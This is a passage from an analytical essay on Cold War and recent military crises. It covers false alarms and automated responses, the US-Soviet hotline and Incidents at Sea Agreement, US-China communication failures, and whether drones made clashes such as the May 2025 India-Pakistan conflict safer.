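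Critics have challenged Sagan on several grounds. Todd La Porte, a leading researcher on high-reliability organisations, objected that La Porte's own group had described how some organisations manage danger and had never promised that they would not fail. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that most supposed close calls were not very close, and that prudent people and working safeguards explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, makes a blunter version of this argument about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to defend keeping land-based missiles.

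The critics are right that a false alarm does not easily lead to a launch. In the American cases, several people would have had to make the same mistake, and they didn't. Sagan replies that the checks worked in favourable conditions. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes a Soviet missile exercise in March 1980 in which one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In June, officers dismissed the false missiles mainly because the sensors detected no launches. If the chip had failed on the night of the March exercise, the sensors would have been reporting real launches. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, also argues that errors could coincide at a worse moment.

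Each country's precautions could also have prompted more precautions from the other. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and was told in reply that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. After the alarms of 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers on alert and go on alert themselves. A Pentagon official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

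Leaders' caution explains the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis better than procedure does. The procedure pointed towards a strike, and Kennedy set it aside. He and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, but neither could stop a plane from getting lost or a local commander from firing. Caution explains little about the false alarms, most of which ended before a head of government had anything to decide.

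Eight episodes are too few to show how much of this was luck. They are the three on 27 October, the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, and Able Archer. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all eight was 92 per cent. At 10 per cent each it was 43 per cent, and at 50 per cent it was less than half of 1 per cent. The fact that none led to nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but only weak evidence for a 1 per cent risk over a 10 per cent one. That difference matters, because over another eight episodes the chance of war would be 8 per cent at the lower rate and 57 per cent at the higher.

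Even that calculation treats the episodes as independent and equally dangerous, which they weren't. It also ignores survivorship bias, which more archival evidence can't correct. If one of the episodes had led to a full nuclear war, there would probably be no historians to compare them, so people who study close calls will always find that they ended well.

### What automation would have changed

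Automation that checks warnings would have had very different effects from automation that acts on them. The table gives a rough judgement for each episode.

| Episode | What an automatic response might have done | What better machines might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 over Cuba | Bombed a SAM site with a Soviet crew | Little, because the Americans knew what had happened but not who had ordered it |
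| U-2 over the Soviet Union | Shot down a lost plane | The navigational error |
| Submarine B-59 | Treated practice charges or cannon fire as an attack | A launch without Moscow's approval, if the torpedo had needed a code |
| Alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Sent bombers into the air, or retaliated | The false displays, if software had compared them with the sensors |
| Petrov, 1983 | Passed the warning on as genuine | The confusion of sunlight with a missile |
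| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Raised the alert before the rocket's path was clear | The lost notice, if it had gone straight to the radar crews |
| Able Archer 83 | Matched each Soviet alert with an American one | Probably little, because the question was what the other side intended |

The third column gives grounds for optimism. Several of these dangers came from faulty sensors or messages that went astray, and modern equipment handles both better. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that the data it sent matched the data it had received. SAC also changed its orders so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Some remedies required no new technology. In *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, Kramer (1995) found that the crisis pushed Moscow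 towards tighter central control of its nuclear weapons.

A machine would also not have panicked as Savitsky did, but it would have needed a rule for deciding when it was under attack. On B-59, the obvious evidence, explosions and gunfire close to the hull, wrongly suggested an attack. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov judged the situation correctly because he recognised that the Americans were trying to communicate. Petrov similarly asked whether an attacker would start a war with five missiles. A designer could write either test into software, but would have to think of it beforehand.

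The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case for anyone who wants to decide on reprisals in advance. A preset reprisal is meant to deter a rival who might otherwise expect the other side to hesitate, but it can do so only if the rival's leaders control the people who might fire. Moscow had not ordered the shot at Anderson's plane, so a threat aimed at Moscow could have prevented it only if Moscow had given its officers in Cuba firmer orders beforehand.

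The conditions for the strike would not have stopped it either, because the plan of 23 October called for clear evidence of hostile action, and there was such evidence. The plan did not require anyone to establish whether the Soviet government had authorised the attack, and no sensor could have detected that. Before the 1963 hotline, Kennedy had no quick and direct way to ask Khrushchev. The advisers also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons as well as for the missiles in the photographs. Knowing this would have changed their estimate of the risks, but anyone programming the reprisal that week would have left it out.

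McNamara expected to lose planes every day if the flights continued, so an automatic reprisal for each loss would have meant a series of strikes while Kennedy and Khrushchev were still exchanging letters. A single strike on one SAM site might have ended there, since Khrushchev wanted a way out and might have accepted the loss of a missile crew whose commander had exceeded his orders. Several nuclear states have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. These pledges would not cover a preset conventional strike like this one, even though it could start the sequence McNamara feared.

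After the crisis, American officials considered a more careful plan in case Cuba's defences shot down another U-2. The CIA's *The NSC Executive Committee* contains a proposal to state the American position to Moscow, destroy the SAM site responsible, and then contact Moscow again. American aircraft would attack the remaining sites only if Moscow's answer was unsatisfactory. Moscow would have had a chance to explain, and perhaps to discipline its officers, before the larger attack. Software could follow the same steps if its designers built in the pauses, but a commander losing aircraft every day would have reason to shorten them.

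## Did hotlines and rules at sea work during confrontations?

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and on the last day Moscow broadcast its answer over the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

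The hotline was a teletype, so the leaders exchanged printed messages rather than speaking. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), archived by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The archive also records the American view that the link should generally be used only for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

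### The hotline in two Middle East wars

For almost four years, Washington and Moscow used the hotline only for New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a private website. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent it at 7:47 a.m. Washington time. It arrived twelve minutes later at the Pentagon, since the White House had no terminal. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned this, he had the line extended to the White House.

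The hotline was most useful three days later, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. Israel called the attack a mistake. American carriers launched aircraft towards the scene. Moscow could easily have misread the launch, because Egypt, which it supported, had just accused American carrier aircraft of bombing it. Johnson had called that charge "wholly false" in his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

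The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* records that an American official telephoned the Soviet embassy to say that eight aircraft were going only to investigate. Johnson gave Kosygin the same assurance over the hotline. This was not quite true, because the fleet had declared the attackers hostile and sent armed aircraft to defend the ship, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. The message was accurate on the point that mattered most to Moscow, that the United States was not joining the war. But if the pilots had fired on a boat that turned out to be Egyptian, Kosygin would have had good reason to distrust the next message.

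Leaders also used the hotline to make threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and Israel halted that day.

In October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the hotline mattered less. By most accounts, Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon exchanged hotline messages on 23 October about breaches of a ceasefire. But the most dangerous message of the war came the next day through Ambassador Dobrynin. In it, Brezhnev said he might have to consider intervening alone if Washington would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire. The United States chose to respond by putting its forces on alert worldwide and moving its carriers, which it expected Moscow to notice, although the hotline was available and faster. The Department of Defense's *Communications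 Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) still described the hotline as the quickest and most direct connection in an emergency.

### Rules for captains

A message between leaders can't help a captain who has two minutes to avoid a ship crossing his bow. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

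By FAS's summary, the agreement told ships and aircraft to:

- avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy sea traffic
- keep a safe distance when shadowing a ship
- use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close together, and warn nearby ships of submarine exercises
- refrain from simulated attacks, from launching objects towards ships and from shining lights on their bridges
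- approach with great caution in the air, with no aerobatics over ships

The signals dealt with a common cause of confusion. A carrier normally turns into the wind to launch aircraft, and a destroyer following closely may see it suddenly swing towards them. The carrier can signal the reason for the turn beforehand, but this works only if somebody on the other vessel is watching for the signal, which is harder to assume when that vessel is uncrewed.

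The two sides also agreed to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and to report incidents through the naval attachés in each capital. A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

The agreement did not set minimum distances. The Soviet Union wanted them, but the U.S. Navy refused and preferred general rules of good seamanship. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, which was still unsettled 45 years later. The article argues for fixed distances because American captains must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and without a set distance they have to judge when a low, fast pass shows it. But with fixed distances, a navy could close off a stretch of water simply by putting a ship in it.

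The agreement also left encounters between submarines to each navy's discretion, at American insistence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. It did not limit how many ships each side could send, what weapons they could carry or how close they could bring those weapons to the other fleet.

### A yearly meeting of naval officers

Delegations of naval officers met every year to review the incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) dates the first review to May 1973. The meetings let each navy complain without involving heads of government, and they continued when relations were bad.

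The clearest example came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times, mostly around USS Harlan County, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the May review of the agreement. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* credits a Pentagon legal adviser with the winning argument, which was that postponement might let Moscow claim a breach and reopen the whole agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where they declined the more lavish entertainment and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

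The complaints seem to have had some effect. In 1983 John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The United States had in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising a navy programme, but he described concessions by both sides, which makes his account more credible. Good meetings did not always prevent harassment, however. Later that year, after the South Korean airliner was shot down, Soviet ships interfered with the American search for wreckage.

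### Two fleets in October 1973

The agreement's hardest test came when it was less than 17 months old. The United States had 48 naval ships in the Mediterranean when the war began on 6 October 1973, and about 60, including three attack carriers, by the end of the month. The Soviet squadron grew faster. The table compares figures from Bouchard's *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (1988) with those from Goldstein and Zhukov's *A Tale of Two Fleets* (2004).

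| Date | Soviet vessels (Bouchard) | Soviet vessels (Goldstein and Zhukov) | Anti-ship missiles in a first Soviet salvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 57 | 58 | About 20 |
| 24 October | 80 | 88 | About 40 |
| 31 October | 95 | 96 | 80 to 88 |

The carrier Independence left Athens on 7 October for an area south of Crete, and a Soviet destroyer followed it. A second carrier, Franklin D. Roosevelt, moved to the central Mediterranean, and a third, John F. Kennedy, waited west of Gibraltar. After Brezhnev's message of 24 October, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, an alert level above normal peacetime readiness, and ordered the other two carriers to join Independence. Soviet warships gathered off Egypt and around the American groups.

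Striking first would have given either fleet a strong advantage. Soviet ships followed the American carriers, ready to hit them before their aircraft could take off. The Americans assigned ships and aircraft to follow those Soviet ships and destroy their missiles before launch. Washington made the carriers easier targets by confining them to small areas as a political signal. Yevgenii Semenov, an officer on the Soviet squadron's staff, had written in his journal that January, "We are kamikazes." He meant that hardly any Soviet ship would survive an American air attack, so all of them had to fire first. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that victory would have depended partly on who struck first.

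None of this violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A cruiser with missiles that could fly 250 nautical miles could threaten a carrier while keeping a safe distance from it. In the earlier model of striking first, the rules could reduce the chance that either side would mistake a collision or a mock attack for the start of a war, but they did not change the rewards for shooting first.

### Whether the two navies kept the rules

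Bouchard judges the rules at sea favourably. There were no collisions, and Soviet aircraft did not harass the American fleet as they had in earlier years. The carriers used the agreed signals, and Soviet ships stayed out of their formations. Crews committed some breaches, which Bouchard calls minor. They pointed guns and missile launchers at American ships, fired flares at aircraft and shone searchlights at night.

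Goldstein and Zhukov, who use Semenov's journal and other Russian sources, describe a rougher encounter. On 19 October Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, the American commander, asked his Soviet counterpart by semaphore to respect the agreement and stop aiming weapons at American ships. The State Department also complained to Moscow. Soviet staff officers thought American jets and helicopters were breaking the rules just as much, but naval headquarters ordered the squadron to comply more closely. The improvement ended on 26 October, when Soviet ships and submarines began practising attacks with the actual American carriers as targets.

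The two accounts draw partly on different evidence. Bouchard relied heavily on letters American officers wrote about fifteen years later, and they may have remembered the absence of collisions better than the pointed guns. The accounts may also differ over what counts as a simulated attack. The agreement's text bans simulating attacks by aiming weapons at a passing ship, but a squadron can practise finding a carrier, getting into position and passing on target data without aiming a launcher at anyone. On that reading, much of the exercise was legal, though it went against the spirit of the agreement.

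The ban on aiming did have a practical use here. Bouchard suggests that the Americans may have recognised the exercise as an exercise only because nobody saw the final steps of a launch, such as missile doors opening or a targeting radar locking on. If crews never aim at each other in peacetime, aiming becomes a useful warning, and each casual breach makes that warning less reliable.

Other movements were easy to misread. On 16 October the Soviet missile ships behind Independence left to refuel, and ships armed only with guns replaced them. One American analyst later wondered whether this was a conciliatory gesture. The Soviet commander, Vice Admiral Yevgenii Volobuyev, also misled the Americans on purpose. "Let them be nervous," he said. His crew dropped a grenade as if to signal to a submarine, and American aircraft searched harder for one.

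The rules also bound only two of the navies in the area. Israeli missile boats sank a Soviet merchant ship, and on 16 October Soviet vessels at a Syrian port fired on approaching Israeli jets. On 25 October two fast boats headed towards the Independence group, but the Americans identified them as Israeli before anyone had to decide whether to shoot.

Moving the US carriers away eased the standoff. Murphy had suggested letting them leave their fixed areas, and on 30 October Washington agreed. They moved west, which made them harder to target, and the Soviet groups began to disperse on 3 November. Bouchard doubts that Moscow expected a war with the United States, since it had kept more than half of its Black Sea cruisers and destroyers at home. Goldstein and Zhukov think the Soviet squadron was much more ready to fight than earlier writers believed. Both views could be right if Moscow wanted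 peace while its captains prepared to fire first.

### The Black Sea and the incident figures

On 12 February 1988, two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's territorial waters if they do not threaten that state. Soviet warships warned them to leave and then deliberately bumped them. The damage was slight, and the crisis ended there.

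CNAS cites Soviet "shouldering" in the 1980s as a breach of the 1972 agreement, and Pedrozo (2012) lists the Black Sea collision among the agreement's problems. The U.S. Naval Institute article treats the dispute as mainly about the law of the sea. That seems more accurate, since the agreement covered the high seas and the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships were allowed to be where the collision happened. They later negotiated a shared interpretation of the rules on innocent passage.

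Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement taking effect. This is the best-known evidence in the agreement's favour, but Bouchard says that incidents had already been declining since 1970, as relations between the two countries improved. That improvement also made the agreement possible, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the agreement itself caused.

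The incident counts are also unreliable. A review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, says it lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At 40 a year, the Soviet Navy alone would have passed that total in eight years, so the two sources are probably counting different things. Accounts of a single episode can conflict too. The American commander in the Jordanian crisis of 1970 remembered both fleets behaving normally, while Goldstein and Zhukov describe Soviet crews loading missiles onto their launchers in plain view.

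Zhang's *Beyond Competition*, a Chinese historian's study of the American negotiating records, concludes more sceptically that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation", because each government wanted fewer incidents only in ways that suited its strategy. The events of October 1973 support much of this. But a confrontation is safer without collisions, particularly when both sides are ready to fire.

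### When Beijing did not pick up

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan. Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. The two countries had signed an agreement on maritime military consultations in 1998, but it provided for meetings and lacked detailed rules for encounters like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement.

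On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked that day to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but Beijing refused. The Chinese defence ministry said that by using force the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

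Neither delay led to fighting, but both crises were moving slowly. Once the EP-3 had landed and the balloon was in the sea, nothing worse was likely to happen in the next hour. When the fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean in 1973, the situation could have worsened within that time.

### A tool or a reward

CNAS thinks Beijing treats military links as a reward for American behaviour it considers less hostile, whereas Washington sees them as most useful when relations are worst. Chinese officials instead argue that the main danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and that rules for safe encounters make those operations easier to continue. In 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said the best way to prevent incidents was for militaries to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to a seat belt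 that encourages a reckless driver to speed.

On this view, political trust has to come first, and without it a hotline helps Washington manage the consequences of conduct it doesn't intend to change. Chinese officers also have a practical reason to stay silent. They can't say much until the party leadership has agreed on a position, and an early answer might commit the government to an account that turns out to be wrong, as Washington's first account of the Vincennes shootdown did.

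The Chinese argument is strongest for routine patrols, where some risk may discourage the other side from coming closer. It is much weaker after a collision, because refusing a call cannot undo the patrol. It also fits poorly with Chinese military doctrine, which CNAS says strongly emphasizes keeping control in a crisis.

Washington has not always followed its own principle either. U.S. officials considered postponing the 1980 naval review, and Congress restricted military cooperation with Moscow after Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* sets out an American case against giving China an agreement like the 1972 one. One reason is that it would raise the Chinese navy's status. This reasoning treats a safety agreement as a reward, which is close to what Americans accuse Beijing of doing.

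### Galwan

India and China had rules for their disputed Himalayan border, and their local commanders could speak directly. On 6 June 2020 the commanders agreed to pull back from a confrontation. Nine days later, a dispute over that withdrawal turned into a fight in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own.

The best evidence that earlier agreements limited the killing is that the Indian soldiers had guns but did not use them. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that they were armed but had followed a long-standing practice, based on agreements of 1996 and 2005, of not using firearms in such confrontations. He was answering critics who asked why the men had gone unarmed, so he had a reason to stress the rule. The soldiers may have held their fire for other reasons. They were fighting at close quarters in the dark, where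 shooting could have hit their own side, and both governments had nuclear weapons and little wish for a war.

The rule weakened after the fight at Galwan. India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms in exceptional circumstances, and that September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire on the border in 45 years. The soldiers had kept to the rule during the fight, but the deaths made India less willing to rely on it.

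## Do drones give rivals a safer way to clash?

India loosened its rules on firearms after Galwan because soldiers had died there. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reservist, argues that governments react much more mildly when a clash destroys only machines.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses the term "remote-controlled restraint" for the idea that states retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crew. When a crew is killed or captured, leaders get angry and take bigger risks to punish those responsible. Governments also retaliate to prevent further attacks and avoid looking weak, but they usually try to match the response to the harm, and losing a machine does less harm. The loss is also easier to keep quiet, because there is no prisoner to bring home or funeral to hold.

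The theory concerns what happens once drones are in use. Lin-Greenberg accepts the older worry that leaders will send drones where they would not risk a pilot.

### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

In autumn 2017, Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in war games with 28 people who had military experience (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre.

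In the scenario, an invented American ally called Dakastan is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

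| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher alert level or a show of force. One participant joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But even the proposed strikes were limited. One team chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from Dakastani airspace.

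The teams that lost a drone worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drone flights and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. That plan would have put pilots back within range of Katunia's missiles, so the next shootdown could have killed a pilot.

Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but the split is unlikely to be an accident. If three teams had favoured strikes for reasons unrelated to the crew, the chance that they were exactly the three that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

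The teams that lost a crewed aircraft also read about four deaths, so they may have been reacting to the deaths, the attack on a crewed aircraft, or both. A follow-up survey of 158 US military officers separated the two. The officers chose from five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force and a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured. An attack on people therefore seems to provoke a stronger response even when nobody dies.

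Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that the wargames can show that a reaction is plausible but can't predict a real crisis. The players faced a script rather than a live opponent, and they may have taken more risks because nothing real was at stake. Civilian leaders might pay more attention to public opinion, and people from other countries might react differently. He also expects a state to show less restraint if a rival keeps shooting down its drones, especially if the state has few of them.

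The games probably exaggerate how readily governments strike after losing a crew. Kennedy put off the planned reprisal when a missile killed Major Anderson over Cuba. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States responded with a large mobilisation but no strikes. Military planners may recommend force that a president then declines to use, so responses to losing drones and losing crewed aircraft may differ less in reality than in the games.

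### Three drones and a jet

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 resembled the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia ignored the incident in public and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But Russia may have responded more strongly partly because the jet was the second aircraft it had lost to Turkey in two months.

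In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Donald Trump said that having "nobody in the drone" had made a big difference, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The case suggests that whether an aircraft has a crew matters more than its price. The wargames could not easily separate the two, because the uncrewed Predator cost about $4 million and the crewed MC-12 $17 million. But US restraint in 2019 was not automatic. Trump wrote the day after the shootdown that he had called off air strikes shortly before they were due.

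On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The United States lost the drone and did not respond with force. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The Russian pilot had less reason to hold back because the agreement did not protect the drone and destroying it would kill no Americans, although he was still risking his own life.

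All three drone losses ended without a wider fight. But writers use such cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases can't show how often restraint fails.

### Half a rung, and more clashes

A government that wants to show resolve has few options between a protest and an attack that kills people. Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, thinks uncrewed systems could provide another. In a serious crisis, the United States and China might deliberately send machines forward and shoot at each other's machines to apply pressure while leaving room to stop. He calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Lin-Greenberg (2025) similarly argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones add rungs to the ladder.

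Adding another step in escalation also makes it easier for rivals to start escalating. Shugart compares this to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that rivals who feel safe from a major war become more willing to fight small ones. Lin-Greenberg calls the problem moral hazard, because leaders will risk more clashes if they expect little harm from them.

For example, in 2025 Russia was more willing to send drones than jets into NATO airspace, and NATO was more willing to fire on them. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia often sent drones, and NATO countries usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

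In a 2016 survey, CNAS asked experts and members of the public about each step in such a clash. The table's figures on sending aircraft and shooting them down come from AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, and those on escalation come from CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*.

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Would send one into contested territory | Almost 70% | 38% |
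| Would shoot down a rival's | 71% | 58% |
| Would escalate after losing one | 23% | 64% |
| All three multiplied together | About 11% | About 14% |

Multiplying the answers is crude because it treats opinions as probabilities, but it shows how far the larger number of clashes could cancel out the benefit of restraint. On these figures, drones would lead to more than twice as many shootdowns but only slightly fewer escalations. CNAS also gives a wider gap for shootdowns, 72 per cent against 45. With those numbers, drones would lead to marginally more escalations.

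Every team in the wargames started after an aircraft had been sent out and shot down, so the games couldn't measure whether drones make rivals more likely to send aircraft or shoot them down. The games support the claim that a drone incident is safer than a similar incident with a crewed aircraft, but they don't show that two rivals with many drones are safer than two rivals with few.

### Four days in May 2025

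The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the most important test so far of whether drones give nuclear powers a safer way to clash. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Fighting began on 7 May and lasted four days. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since their 1999 war.

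The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a detailed early reconstruction, warns that false claims have left parts of the story uncertain, particularly the drone attacks.

| When | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Struck nine sites that it linked to militants, and avoided military targets | Apparently shot down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May and next morning | Sent attack drones against air-defence radars in the morning | Apparently sent drones and missiles towards 15 places overnight, but denied it |
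| Night of 8–9 May | Sent armed drones against four air-defence sites | Apparently sent another wave of drones, and denied it again |
| Night of 9–10 May | Attacked at least 11 military sites with missiles and drones | Fired ballistic missiles and larger attack drones at Indian bases |
| 10 May | Agreed to a ceasefire in the afternoon | Agreed to a ceasefire in the afternoon |

India and Pakistan used drones differently. Pakistan seems to have sent many cheap drones to clutter Indian radar screens and locate air defences, along with some armed drones. India used Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones against Pakistani radars, probably with target drones as decoys. The Stimson Center found no evidence that either side flew a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace.

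Drones seem to have caused few of the deaths. Fewer than 200 people died in the conflict, and more than 50 of them died from firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The two armies used small arms, mortars and artillery there, much as they had for decades.

### Did the drones slow the escalation?

Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire across the Line of Control and ballistic missiles. Neither military reacted to them with extreme alarm, which suggests they could be useful in future conflicts without causing much escalation. Both sides said they had shot down many drones, and neither seems to have retaliated for the losses, which fits remote-controlled restraint. The Diplomat (2025) also describes drones as a lower-level option, but notes that some analysts consider this view precarious for India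 and Pakistan.

Pakistan's denials made the exchange harder to control. In Lin-Greenberg's theory, secrecy can help because the side that loses a drone can ignore the loss, but here the side that sent the drones denied sending them. India said its reply on 8 May was "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's attack. To Pakistanis, whose government had just denied any such attack, the reply looked like new aggression, and Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India may have thought the reply excessive, because it reached Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, also sees a trade-off between deniable strikes and the risk of miscalculation.

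The choice of targets was dangerous too, because each radar that India destroyed made a later air attack on Pakistan easier. In the earlier model of striking first, this raises S for Pakistan, because Pakistan would suffer more if it waited for the next attack. Brookings warns that a military may see attacks on its air defences as preparation for a larger attack. India did launch a larger attack two nights later, on Pakistani airbases, and the earlier drone strikes may have helped its missiles get through.

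An Indian air marshal gave the most direct evidence that the drone attacks led to the missile strikes. He said India's leaders decided to "strike where it would hurt" after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. He was justifying his own side's decision, but his account fits the order of events.

Without drones, the two governments might have turned to missiles on 8 May, or the fighting might have ended on 7 May. The Stimson Center considers the second outcome possible because India had hit its chosen targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down Indian aircraft. Drones gave Pakistan a cheap way to do a little more, and India a way to respond. They probably made the middle two days less deadly than missile strikes would have, but they didn't keep the conflict at that level.

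Accidents do not seem to have driven the escalation. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) drew on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and judged the escalation mainly deliberate. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start where this one ended. Dawn's *Crisis brakes* (2025) similarly warns of an escalation ladder whose lower rungs are "cluttered" with drones. If both governments come to treat drone attacks as the normal opening move, drones will no longer give them much room to clash without serious fighting.

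### The agreements that held and those that didn't

India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the day after the Pahalgam attack. The treaty had divided the rivers of the Indus basin since 1960 and survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft, stopped trade, and threatened to suspend all its agreements with India, including the Simla Agreement of 1972, under which the two countries are supposed to settle disputes between themselves. A ceasefire that had largely held along the Line of Control since 2021 collapsed after India's first strikes.

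India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities survived. Some of McClafferty's interviewees credited it with keeping the fighting away from sensitive sites. It may have helped, but India had little to gain and a great deal to lose from hitting a declared nuclear facility. Suspending the water treaty, by contrast, let India put pressure on Pakistan without using force. As with the limits on submarines and gas in the Second World War, whether an agreement survives seems to depend more on what a state would gain by breaking it than on the agreement's legal form.

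The 1988 agreement also did not prevent a dangerous strike near Pakistan's nuclear command. At about 2:30 a.m. Pakistan time on 10 May, India struck Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. The base shares a large military compound with the organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, although the organisation's offices are more than a kilometre away. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistani leaders could still have feared that India was preparing to destroy their nuclear command.

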